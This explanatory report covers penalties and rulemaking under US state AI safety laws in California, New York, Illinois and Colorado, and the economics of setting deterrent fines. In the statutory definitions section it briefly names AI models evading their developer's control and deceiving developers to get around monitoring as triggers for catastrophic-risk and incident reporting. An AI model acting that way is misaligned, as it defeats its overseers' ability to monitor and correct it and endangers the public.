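# Civil penalties and rulemaking in state AI safety laws

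## What the state AI laws require and who enforces them

Several US states now have laws that require companies to publish safety plans for their most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, report serious incidents, or explain automated decisions to the people affected. California enacted the first law on the most powerful models in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Two statutes that Colorado passed in 2026 instead cover the everyday use of AI in chatbots and in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. A company that breaks one of these laws risks a civil penalty, but in nearly every case the state's attorney general must go to court to obtain it. Some of the statutes also let a public official write detailed rules on points the legislature left open. Only California's law already binds companies; the duties in the other four start on January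 1, 2027, or later.

### Civil penalties, attorneys general and rulemaking

A civil penalty is money that a law-breaker pays to the state. It requires no criminal conviction or proof that anybody suffered a loss. Under the AI laws, failing to publish a document on time can be enough. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the money goes into a fund attached to the attorney general's office. Damages go to the injured person instead, and a court sets them by the size of the injury. The Illinois, New York and Colorado automated-decision laws each state that they create no new private right of action, so a member of the public cannot sue a company merely for violating them. People can still sue on older grounds, such as discrimination.

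A criminal fine also goes to the state, but only after a conviction, for which prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and involves no payment. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, an employee who works on safety at an AI company and suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can seek an injunction to halt the retaliation while the case runs, and the company cannot have the order suspended by appealing. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let each state's attorney general seek only money. Gluck's side-by-side analysis, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, lists injunctions among the New York remedies, but the enforcement section of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, has no such provision.

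The attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and is elected in most states. The office defends the state in court, advises its agencies and sues on the public's behalf, often under consumer protection laws that broadly ban unfair or deceptive business practices. In a penalty case, the attorney general decides whether to sue. A judge then decides whether the company broke the law and, if so, how much it should pay, up to the statute's maximum.

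Rulemaking is how an agency or attorney general, authorised by a statute, issues binding rules that fill in the law. Suppose a landlord in Denver uses screening software to rank applicants and turns one down. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the landlord to give the applicant, within thirty days, a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. "We used a scoring tool" is plain language, but so is a page explaining that the score drew on credit history and an old eviction filing and put the applicant below the cut-off. The statute alone does not settle which is enough, and a landlord who guesses wrong has broken the law. Legislators therefore directed the attorney general to clarify the duty by rule before it takes effect, and suggested examples for particular sectors, since a refused mortgage and a refused university place call for different explanations.

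### The five statutes

The table uses two terms from the frontier laws, which cover the most powerful models. A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. DIGIT is the office in New York's Department of Financial Services that administers the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology.

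| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Who may write rules | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Attorney general | No general power; the Office of Emergency Services may recognise equivalent federal reporting standards | January 1, 2026 |
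| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Framework and model reports; incidents within 72 hours; file ownership and contact details | Attorney general; DIGIT for filing failures | DIGIT | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit | Attorney general; state emergency management agency for filing failures | No general power | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
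| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses that make or use ADMT for important decisions about people | Document the tool; notify people; explain bad outcomes; offer correction and human review | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must write some of them | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Operators of public chatbots | Disclose that the service is AI; protect minors; respond to talk of self-harm; report yearly | Mainly the attorney general | Attorney general; rules are optional | January 1, 2027 |

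Lawyers disagree on how consistent the three frontier laws are with one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states anyway. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first view is right about the definitions, which share long passages almost word for word. The duties differ more. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

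The largest difference is the Illinois audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Each year a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version.

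Illinois does not require audits or frameworks until 2028. The subsection on transparency reports, the shorter documents that accompany each new model, has no start date of its own, so the reports appear to be required from 2027, when the rest of the act takes effect.

Colorado's chatbot law also takes effect in stages. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), a fiscal note by the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, lists a formal effective date of August 12, 2026, with operators' duties starting on January 1, 2027, and the first annual report due on July 1, 2027. In an earlier version of the note, the analysts assumed that the attorney general would handle most cases. According to the campaign group Healthier Colorado (2026), penalties come from the state's general consumer protection act. The Colorado Attorney General's Office acknowledges that the chatbot law does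 not require rules but thinks they would help, for instance on what an annual report should contain.

### The 10^26 and $500 million thresholds

In the frontier laws, an operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete that many, and ten thousand such chips running together at full speed would need just under four months. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust an existing model through further training, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run for which it intends to use that much computing power, even if it has no finished model.

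Computing power is a stand-in for what a model can do. It is useful because a company can estimate it before training begins, which is much harder to do for a model's abilities. The California State Assembly, in a committee analysis of SB 53, described the bill's targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models" and called the bill much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 proposal that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

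The revenue threshold divides frontier developers into two tiers. Those with revenue below $500 million, including that of affiliated companies, must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Larger developers must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally.

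In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. If a laboratory with $100 million in revenue loses control of its frontier model and someone dies as a result, it must report the incident. But if it does not, these clauses give the attorney general no penalty to seek. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to whether its models are dangerous, because a heavily funded start-up can train a very large model before it sells much. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings. It wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it expected that they might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

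### Catastrophic risk, and the frontier AI framework

Catastrophic risk has the same core definition in all three frontier laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

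- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal activity. A chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice in separate conversations would almost certainly fall outside the definition, no matter how many of them it hurt.

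A related but separate term, "critical safety incident", defines the events that trigger a report. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), if either causes death or injury. Even if no one is injured, it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

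The frontier AI framework is the published plan in which a large frontier developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company would regard a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights. The company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards itself, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it departs from them. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test. This approach spares legislators from specifying engineering practices they do not know, but a company that promises little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

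### Laws on consumer decisions and chatbots

Colorado's statutes address smaller and far more common harms. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) described this division among the states in October 2025, when some were considering bills on frontier models and others were concentrating on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

SB 26-189 has no computing or revenue threshold. It applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, with exemptions for some businesses that other laws already regulate. To "materially influence" a decision, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. The tool's developer must tell the business using it, which the act calls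 the deployer, about intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The deployer must give people notice beforehand and an explanation after an adverse outcome. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision.

HB 26-1263 covers services open to the public that mainly simulate human conversation. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages. If they know a user is a minor, they may not offer rewards for continued use and must take technically feasible measures against sexually explicit output and simulated emotional dependence. For users of any age, they must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm, and they may not present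 the chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals.

### Why new technology makes fines and rules harder to set

Legislators setting fines for catastrophic AI risk have no equivalent of the decades of accident records available for setting speeding fines. In its findings, the California Legislature therefore described a "concern" that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities. The reporting duties should eventually produce some evidence, but slowly. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's in 2029. If the laws work and serious incidents stay rare, the summaries will contain few incidents, and legislators will still have little evidence for judging whether a fine matches the harm it is meant to prevent.

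Companies also hold most of the relevant facts. A developer knows how much computing power it used, what its tests found and how its staff use unreleased models. State officials mostly learn these things from the developer, in documents that it may redact to protect trade secrets or security. California's legislators found that voluntary reporting by developers had been uneven, which was part of their case for making it compulsory. In Colorado, the difficulty is that although refused loans are common and easy to count, the applicant cannot see whether software tipped the decision, and the bank may not know how its supplier's tool arrived at a score. Whoever writes rules for such tools has to ask the regulated businesses, which have a stake in the rules, how the tools work.

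Legal definitions can also become outdated. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, while cheaper chips could push ordinary products past that threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Colorado's attorney general can clarify "materially influence" by rule, with examples and presumptions. Colorado's law exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models, so a landlord who sorts applicants in one could lose the exemption through a routine software update.

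## Calculating a fine large enough to deter

A legislature that orders companies to publish safety reports also has to decide what it should cost to skip one. Economists approach the question by asking when breaking the law pays. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For a company that weighs only money, this comes down to one line. Let G be the gain from a violation, F the fine, and p the probability that the state detects the violation and obtains the fine. The expected penalty is p × F, and the company complies when

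p × F > G

Suppose that skipping a yearly safety review saves a company $300,000 and that the state punishes one such violation in four. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $250,000, so the company skips the review. The state could deter it by raising the fine above $1.2 million, or by keeping the fine at $1 million and punishing half of all violations.

### From the company's gain to the public's harm

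The gain tells a legislature how large a fine has to be to work, but not how large a fine the violation deserves. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, start from the harm instead. If a violation does harm H, the fine should be

F = H / p

If the fine equals the average harm, H, divided by the chance of punishment, the expected fine is exactly H, so the company breaks the law only if it gains more than everyone else loses. For example, if a skipped review causes $2 million of harm on average and the chance of punishment is one in four, the fine should be $8 million. An advantage of this method is that the state does not need to know the company's gain, which is usually hidden in its private accounts. If bringing a case costs the state money, that cost is added to the fine.

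Under this formula, some companies will pay the fine and keep violating the law because their gain is larger than the harm. Economists accept that result, but a legislature that wants every serious incident reported presumably does not. For a reporting duty like this, the fine has to exceed G / p, even when one missing report does little measurable harm.

Since p and F multiply, a $10 million fine with a 5 percent chance of punishment should deter a company that cares only about money as well as a $1 million fine with a 50 percent chance. Enforcing the larger fine also takes fewer investigators. Becker therefore favoured the highest possible fine combined with modest enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell list several reasons to set a lower fine. For example, people who dislike risk suffer from a small chance of ruin, and that suffering counts against the policy.

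Another reason, which matters more for AI developers, is that if every violation carries the same maximum fine, a company that has committed a small violation may save money by committing a worse one. For example, a developer might discover that it has broken its own safety framework and that an honest incident report would reveal this. If it files the report, it will almost certainly pay $1 million. If it hides the incident, it commits a second violation and risks a $2 million fine, but if the state uncovers only three such cases in ten, its expected fine is $600,000, so hiding costs less than reporting. The remedy, which economists call marginal deterrence, is to make penalties rise with the seriousness of the act, so that somebody who has already broken the law still has a reason not to make things worse. The drawback is that lesser violations may need fines so low that more companies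 commit them.

Courts also make mistakes. Say a court clears a fraction *a* of the guilty companies that come before it and penalises a fraction *c* of the innocent ones, and that investigators look at both kinds equally often. The expected penalty that matters to the company shrinks to

p × F × (1 − a − c)

Wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence, and so do wrongful penalties, because they reduce the advantage of obeying the law. With a $1 million fine and a 50 percent chance of investigation, the fine outweighs gains of up to $500,000 if courts never err. If courts wrongly acquit 20 percent of the violators investigated and wrongly penalize 10 percent of the compliant companies investigated, that limit falls to $350,000. Courts seem likely to make both kinds of error in cases about frontier AI frameworks, because a promise of "appropriate" safeguards gives a judge very little to measure a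 company's conduct against.

### When the harm exceeds everything the company owns

The formula H / p fails for catastrophes because the developer may be unable to pay the fine. Under the frontier laws, property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion. If the chance of punishment is even, the formula gives a fine of $2 billion for damage of that size. That is about four years of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, which would go bankrupt long before it finished paying. A pandemic that began with a model's advice on pathogens could do hundreds of times more damage.

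Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses how this affects behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that would cost $100,000 the same as one that would cost $30,000, since $30,000 is all they can lose. Likewise, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of that loss would fall on other people.

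In Shavell's model, a company spends an amount x on care, and more care lowers the probability q(x) of an accident that causes harm H. Society is best off when x + q(x) × H is as small as possible. A company that must pay for any accident it causes, but whose assets A are less than H, minimises x + q(x) × A instead. Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets could cause a $1 billion disaster, and a $300,000 precaution would cut the yearly risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $1 million a year, so the developer should take it. But it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $200,000, so the developer does not take it. In general, a company spends less on care as its assets fall, and below some level of assets it spends nothing.

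The result is better if the company is liable only when it has been careless. If the law defines the $300,000 precaution as adequate care, a developer that takes it owes nothing even if a disaster occurs. One that does not faces a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing $200 million, an expected cost of $400,000. Taking the precaution is therefore cheaper, even though the developer could still pay only a fifth of the damage. The penalty clauses in the frontier laws have this structure, since a company that complies with the statute and its own framework owes no penalty. The weakness is that Shavell assumes the law demands the right level of care, whereas a frontier developer chooses most of its safeguards itself.

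Shavell considers several other remedies. A state could require risky businesses to buy liability insurance, so that they pay for the expected harm through their premiums. This works if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is. If it cannot, an insured company has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one that could lose its assets. A state could also require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that both requirements can improve decisions about risk but have these same drawbacks. Holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary helps if the parent has money and control. Criminal penalties can deter people whose assets do not cover the harm, though prisons are expensive.

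The remaining option is to regulate safety directly and punish violations before anyone is hurt. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank bursts. The fine for the substandard tank can be much smaller because it only has to match the expected harm, so the company is more likely to be able to pay it. Inspecting a tank may also be easier than tracing a leak. But officials have to estimate the risk from a tank, whereas they can measure the damage from a spill.

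The frontier laws penalise violations such as a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to keep a commitment in a safety framework. The size of the fine should depend on how much the violation adds to the risk of a disaster. The table assumes a $1 billion disaster and a 50 percent chance of punishment.

| Added chance of the disaster | Expected harm | Fine needed (H / p) |
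|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $20 million |

A $1 million maximum is therefore ample if ignoring a safeguard adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a disaster, and far too low if it adds 1 in 100. Nobody can currently say which figure is closer. The risk added by a missing document is even harder to estimate, because a document prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts. Shavell points out that even when the fine is correct, a company that obeys every safety rule pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may build and release more dangerous products than it would if it bore their full cost.

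### What $1 million means to a small and a large developer

Gluck lists caps of $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $57,000 an hour, so a $1 million fine equals about 17.5 hours of its revenue. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $500,000, so it outweighs only gains smaller than that.

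For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine equals ten and a half minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million fine equals about half an hour. A fine this small relative to revenue can still deter, because the condition p × F > G compares the expected penalty with the gain from breaking the law, regardless of revenue. If withholding a report saves a company only $50,000 of staff time, an expected penalty of $500,000 should be enough to make it publish, whether its annual revenue is $500 million or $50 billion.

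The same fine deters a larger company less when the gain from breaking the law grows with revenue. Suppose finishing a required risk assessment would delay a new model that will bring in a tenth of the company's revenue. Each day of delay costs the smaller developer about $137,000 in sales and the larger one $13.7 million. An expected penalty of $500,000 exceeds the sales the smaller company would lose in three and a half days, but equals only about 53 minutes of lost sales at the larger one. With the same even chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $27 million to make a one-day delay worthwhile for the larger company.

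This overstates the gain somewhat, because some customers would simply buy later and sales are not profits. It may also understate the gain if a rival releases first and keeps the customers. Either way, a $1 million cap looks adequate for duties that cost little to perform, such as posting a finished document, but weak for any commitment that would hold back a valuable model, which is the kind a safety framework is meant to secure. A prosecutor who can count several violations in one episode can raise the total, so a company could sometimes pay more than the cap per violation.

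### Flat caps, shares of revenue and shares of training cost

A legislature could set the maximum fine as a percentage of the company's revenue or of the cost of training the model, so that it grows with the company. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a percentage of the cost of the computing power used for training. The figures below are for three imaginary developers, with percentages chosen only to show how the methods differ.

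| Developer | Flat cap | 1% of yearly revenue | 10% of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold: $500 million revenue, $100 million training run | $1 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Very large: $50 billion revenue, $1 billion training run | $1 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| Funded start-up: $50 million revenue, $500 million training run | $1 million | $500,000 | $50 million |

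A fine based on a share of revenue deters best when a company is tempted to keep selling. In the example of the delayed model, a fine of about 0.055 percent of yearly revenue would cancel the gain from each day saved, at both the small company and the large one. This kind of fine works worst for the start-up, which may have a dangerous model and hardly any sales, though the revenue threshold would exempt it from the main penalty clauses anyway. A fine based on a share of training cost would still penalize the start-up, and it bears some relation to how powerful the model is. But if chips or training methods become cheaper, the maximum fine falls even though the model is just as dangerous. This measure also ignores the model's profits, so a model that is cheap to train but sells very well would carry a small fine.

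A flat cap is the most predictable because the amount is written in the law and nobody has to argue in court about accounts. Revenue is reasonably easy to establish for a listed company, but the legislature has to specify whether to count revenue from one state or the whole world, and from AI or the whole corporate group. A fine based on a share of group revenue could cost a retailer with a small AI laboratory far more than a specialist firm that committed the same violation. Training cost is the easiest to dispute because the company holds the records, and reasonable accountants could disagree about whether to include failed runs, salaries, or the use of chips that the company already owned.

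A low flat cap is unfair mainly because it guarantees leniency to the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the developer at the threshold and 0.002 percent for the very large one. Because the cap is only a maximum, a judge can impose a smaller fine on a company that would struggle to pay, but has no way to impose a larger one on a company that would barely notice $1 million.

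A reasonable argument against tying fines to revenue is that, under H / p, two companies that cause the same harm should pay the same fine, whatever they earn. Proportional fines make sense mainly when the fine must outweigh the company's gain from the violation, or when a bigger company's violation does more harm because more people use its product. Both conditions seem likely to hold for frontier models. A maximum set at a fixed sum or a share of revenue, whichever is greater, would work for both small and large companies, but it would still bring disputes over accounting.

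### What happened when people and companies had to pay

A field experiment suggests that people may not respond to fines even roughly as this arithmetic assumes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents often collected their children late, and a teacher had to wait with them. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four had no fine.

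The six centres averaged eight late arrivals a week each before the fine and more than 16 while it was in force. After they dropped the fine at the end of 12 weeks, the number stayed high, averaging almost 19 over the last four weeks. At the four other centres, it fell from ten to about eight.

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. The contract had not specified what would happen if they came late, so parents who were late too often might have feared something unpleasant, such as losing their child's place. Once the centre announced a fine, they had reason to believe it would do nothing worse. The fine was also low compared with a babysitter's pay, which was then 15 to 20 shekels an hour in Israel.

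The experiment is a weak basis for AI policy because it involved small sums, private individuals and certain detection. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine would surely have worked. Later online surveys, which used a similar day-care story and one about income tax, found instead that fines reduced bad behaviour, as the standard theory predicts. Still, the explanation about information could apply to a statute. A developer that had worried about an undefined public reaction to a missing safety report might feel relieved to learn that the penalty is at most $1 million.

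Research on factories is more relevant. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses records of water pollution, inspections and penalties from 1988 to 1996 to study 217 large American pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions. The mills had to measure their discharges and report them every month, so the records included violations even when no inspector had visited. The analysis accounted for regulators inspecting suspicious plants more often.

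One additional fine cut the probability of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this came from the other mills, which had learned that the regulator was prepared to fine somebody. Their reaction alone accounted for a drop of 64 percent, fading to 27 percent in the second year. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. The size of a fine mattered much less than its existence. A fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by only about 0.11 percent.

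This result suggests that the first penalty against an AI developer could change behaviour at all the others even if the sum is modest, which would help a state with a low cap. But a paper mill's violation usually saves some maintenance or treatment costs, which a fine can plausibly match, while a developer under pressure to release a model may have far more at stake. The result also depends on a small group of regulators, since only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines for these pollutants in the period. Shimshack and Ward also cite earlier work by Stafford on maximum rather than actual fines, which found that hazardous waste violations fell after the maximum penalty rose.

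Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared how the likelihood of punishment (p) and its severity (F) affected pollution from American chemical plants. An earlier draft (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014) described the sample as 508 major plants between 1995 and 2001. Where punishment was already fairly likely and fairly severe, raising either one reduced pollution, and raising the likelihood reduced it more. Where both were low, raising either one increased pollution.

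The draft's explanation is that some managers comply partly because they like to think of themselves as law-abiding, and threats can weaken this motive. In a simplified version of the model, suppose a manager's wish to obey is worth $100,000. The state then introduces a fine with an expected cost of $60,000, and the threat reduces the value of that wish by $80,000. The manager's total incentive to comply falls from $100,000 to $80,000. A much larger fine would more than make up for the loss. If AI developers react in the same way, a small fine that the state rarely imposes could do more harm than good at companies that used to publish safety information voluntarily. This is a real possibility, but the argument for it relies on an interpretation of data about wastewater.

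*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2012) found in laboratory experiments that raising the fine (F) deterred violations more than raising the probability of punishment (p) when both changes increased the expected penalty by the same amount. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions. Frontier developers with large compliance departments may respond similarly.

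The broadest review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), is less encouraging about punishment. It combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of treatments. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues drew a parallel with responsive regulation, in which an agency starts with persuasion and turns to harsher measures if a company does not cooperate.

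The review does not show that fines fail, because an average over many offences can hide a strong effect in one industry, and a result that is not statistically significant may just reflect scarce data. Schell-Busey and colleagues complained that researchers had not defined "corporate crime" consistently, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, in its map of research on the rule of law, rates its confidence in their review as low. The most specific evidence comes from studies of paper mills, and it supports actually imposing fines more clearly than it supports making them very large. None of these studies looked at AI developers, and California's law has been in force for less than a year.

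### Reputation, investors and the courts

Defenders of modest caps can reply that the fine is only part of what a violation costs. If the public finds out, customers may leave, the share price may fall and injured people may sue. Let R stand for these losses and r for the probability that they occur. The company then complies when

p × F + r × R > G

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose $50 million if its sales for the year fell by 0.1 percent. Even with r at one half, the expected loss would be $25 million, which is fifty times the expected penalty under a $1 million cap and more than the $13.7 million gained by releasing the model a day early. A small fine could then be useful mainly because the lawsuit publicizes the violation.

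R is a guess, however, and it may be close to zero for the violations that worry legislators most. Customers readily punish a company when its product fails them, but a missing risk assessment does not make a chatbot worse at writing code, and the people in danger from a cyberattack or an engineered virus are mostly not the developer's customers. At the paper mills, formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance, even though they could also have brought bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator. This is only a partial test, because buyers of paper seldom know which mill produced it, while users of a famous chatbot know who made it.

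Investors can both discourage and encourage risk-taking. They dislike scandals and can sue a listed company that has misled them, so false safety statements could cost it well above any cap in these laws. But they also reward growth, and a shareholder with a diversified portfolio may be content for a company to take a risk that could bankrupt it. Shareholders lose at most what they invested, so the judgment-proof problem applies to them as well as to the company.

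Injured people can sue for very large sums, and a published framework could help them show that the developer broke its own rules. But they can recover damages only after the harm has happened, and only up to the value of the developer's assets and insurance. Damages are therefore a good deterrent against a $50 million accident at a rich developer, but a poor one against a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth.

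An injunction would change the calculation most. For the larger developer in the example, a court order keeping the new model off the market for a week would cost about $96 million in sales, and the state would not have to prove how much harm the violation had done. But California's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, and so does the amended text of New York's, although Gluck lists injunctions among New York's remedies. Under those clauses, an attorney general in either state who wanted to stop a release would need another legal basis, such as a consumer protection law if the company had deceived the public. The attorney general would also have to persuade a judge that a false or missing safety document justifies keeping a working product off the market.

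## How legislatures arrived at the current amounts

California and New York both cap the penalty for a large developer's first violation at $1 million, but their legislatures had earlier approved much higher amounts. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill under which one harmful violation could have cost a developer $10 million or more. The governor vetoed it, and the state later settled on the lower cap. New York's legislature approved a $10 million cap in June 2025, which was reduced in changes made after the bill passed.

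### SB 1047 and the cost of training

The March 2024 version of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 let the attorney general seek up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Those percentages stayed in the bill until the end, but legislators changed the amount they were calculated from, and then the violations they applied to.

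The final text counted only computing power, priced at the average market rate for cloud computing at the time of training. If a developer used 50 million chip-hours when cloud companies charged $2 an hour, the penalty would treat its model as having cost $100 million, even if the developer owned the chips and had spent far less. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, approved of this change because a developer could no longer reduce its fine by claiming that the model had been cheap.

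The AI developer Anthropic pressed for a limit on which violations could lead to a fine. In a letter of July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could seek large penalties before any harm had occurred, for falling short of safety standards that researchers were still working out. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and they still discovered many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic asked legislators to restrict enforcement before a disaster to three situations:

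- a developer fails to write, publish or carry out a safety plan;
- it makes materially false statements about the plan;
- it creates an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic called this a deterrence model. The deterrent is weakened by a problem Shavell identified, that a company facing a loss larger than its assets ignores the part it could never pay.

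Wiener amended the bill that August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a change meant to answer concerns about premature enforcement. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and dropped a planned new regulator. On August 21, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between Anthropic's proposal and the original bill. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

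The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) allowed the 10 percent penalty where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if its computing power cost more than $100 million, so the cap for such a model would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. For a $1 billion training run, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill also let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid payment.

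A developer that failed to publish its safety plan would have owed no civil penalty if nobody was hurt and no danger was imminent. The attorney general could have asked a court to order publication, but not to impose a fine. On this point the legislature seems to have given developers more than Anthropic had requested, since Anthropic's letter accepted enforcement against a company with no plan.

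Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, reprints most of Newsom's reasons. He objected that SB 1047 covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do. The extract contains no complaint about the fines, and Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The veto is therefore weak evidence that he rejected the bill because of a large penalty.

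### SB 53, from a blank space to $1 million

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first contained no penalty amounts. The version of July 8, 2025 had one blank for the maximum penalty and another for wilful or reckless violations. For a hearing on July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these provisions vague and set out a scale that Wiener had agreed to add. Penalties under the scale depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

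| | No material risk | Material risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer did not know | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer knew | $100,000 | $1 million, then $10 million for a repeat |

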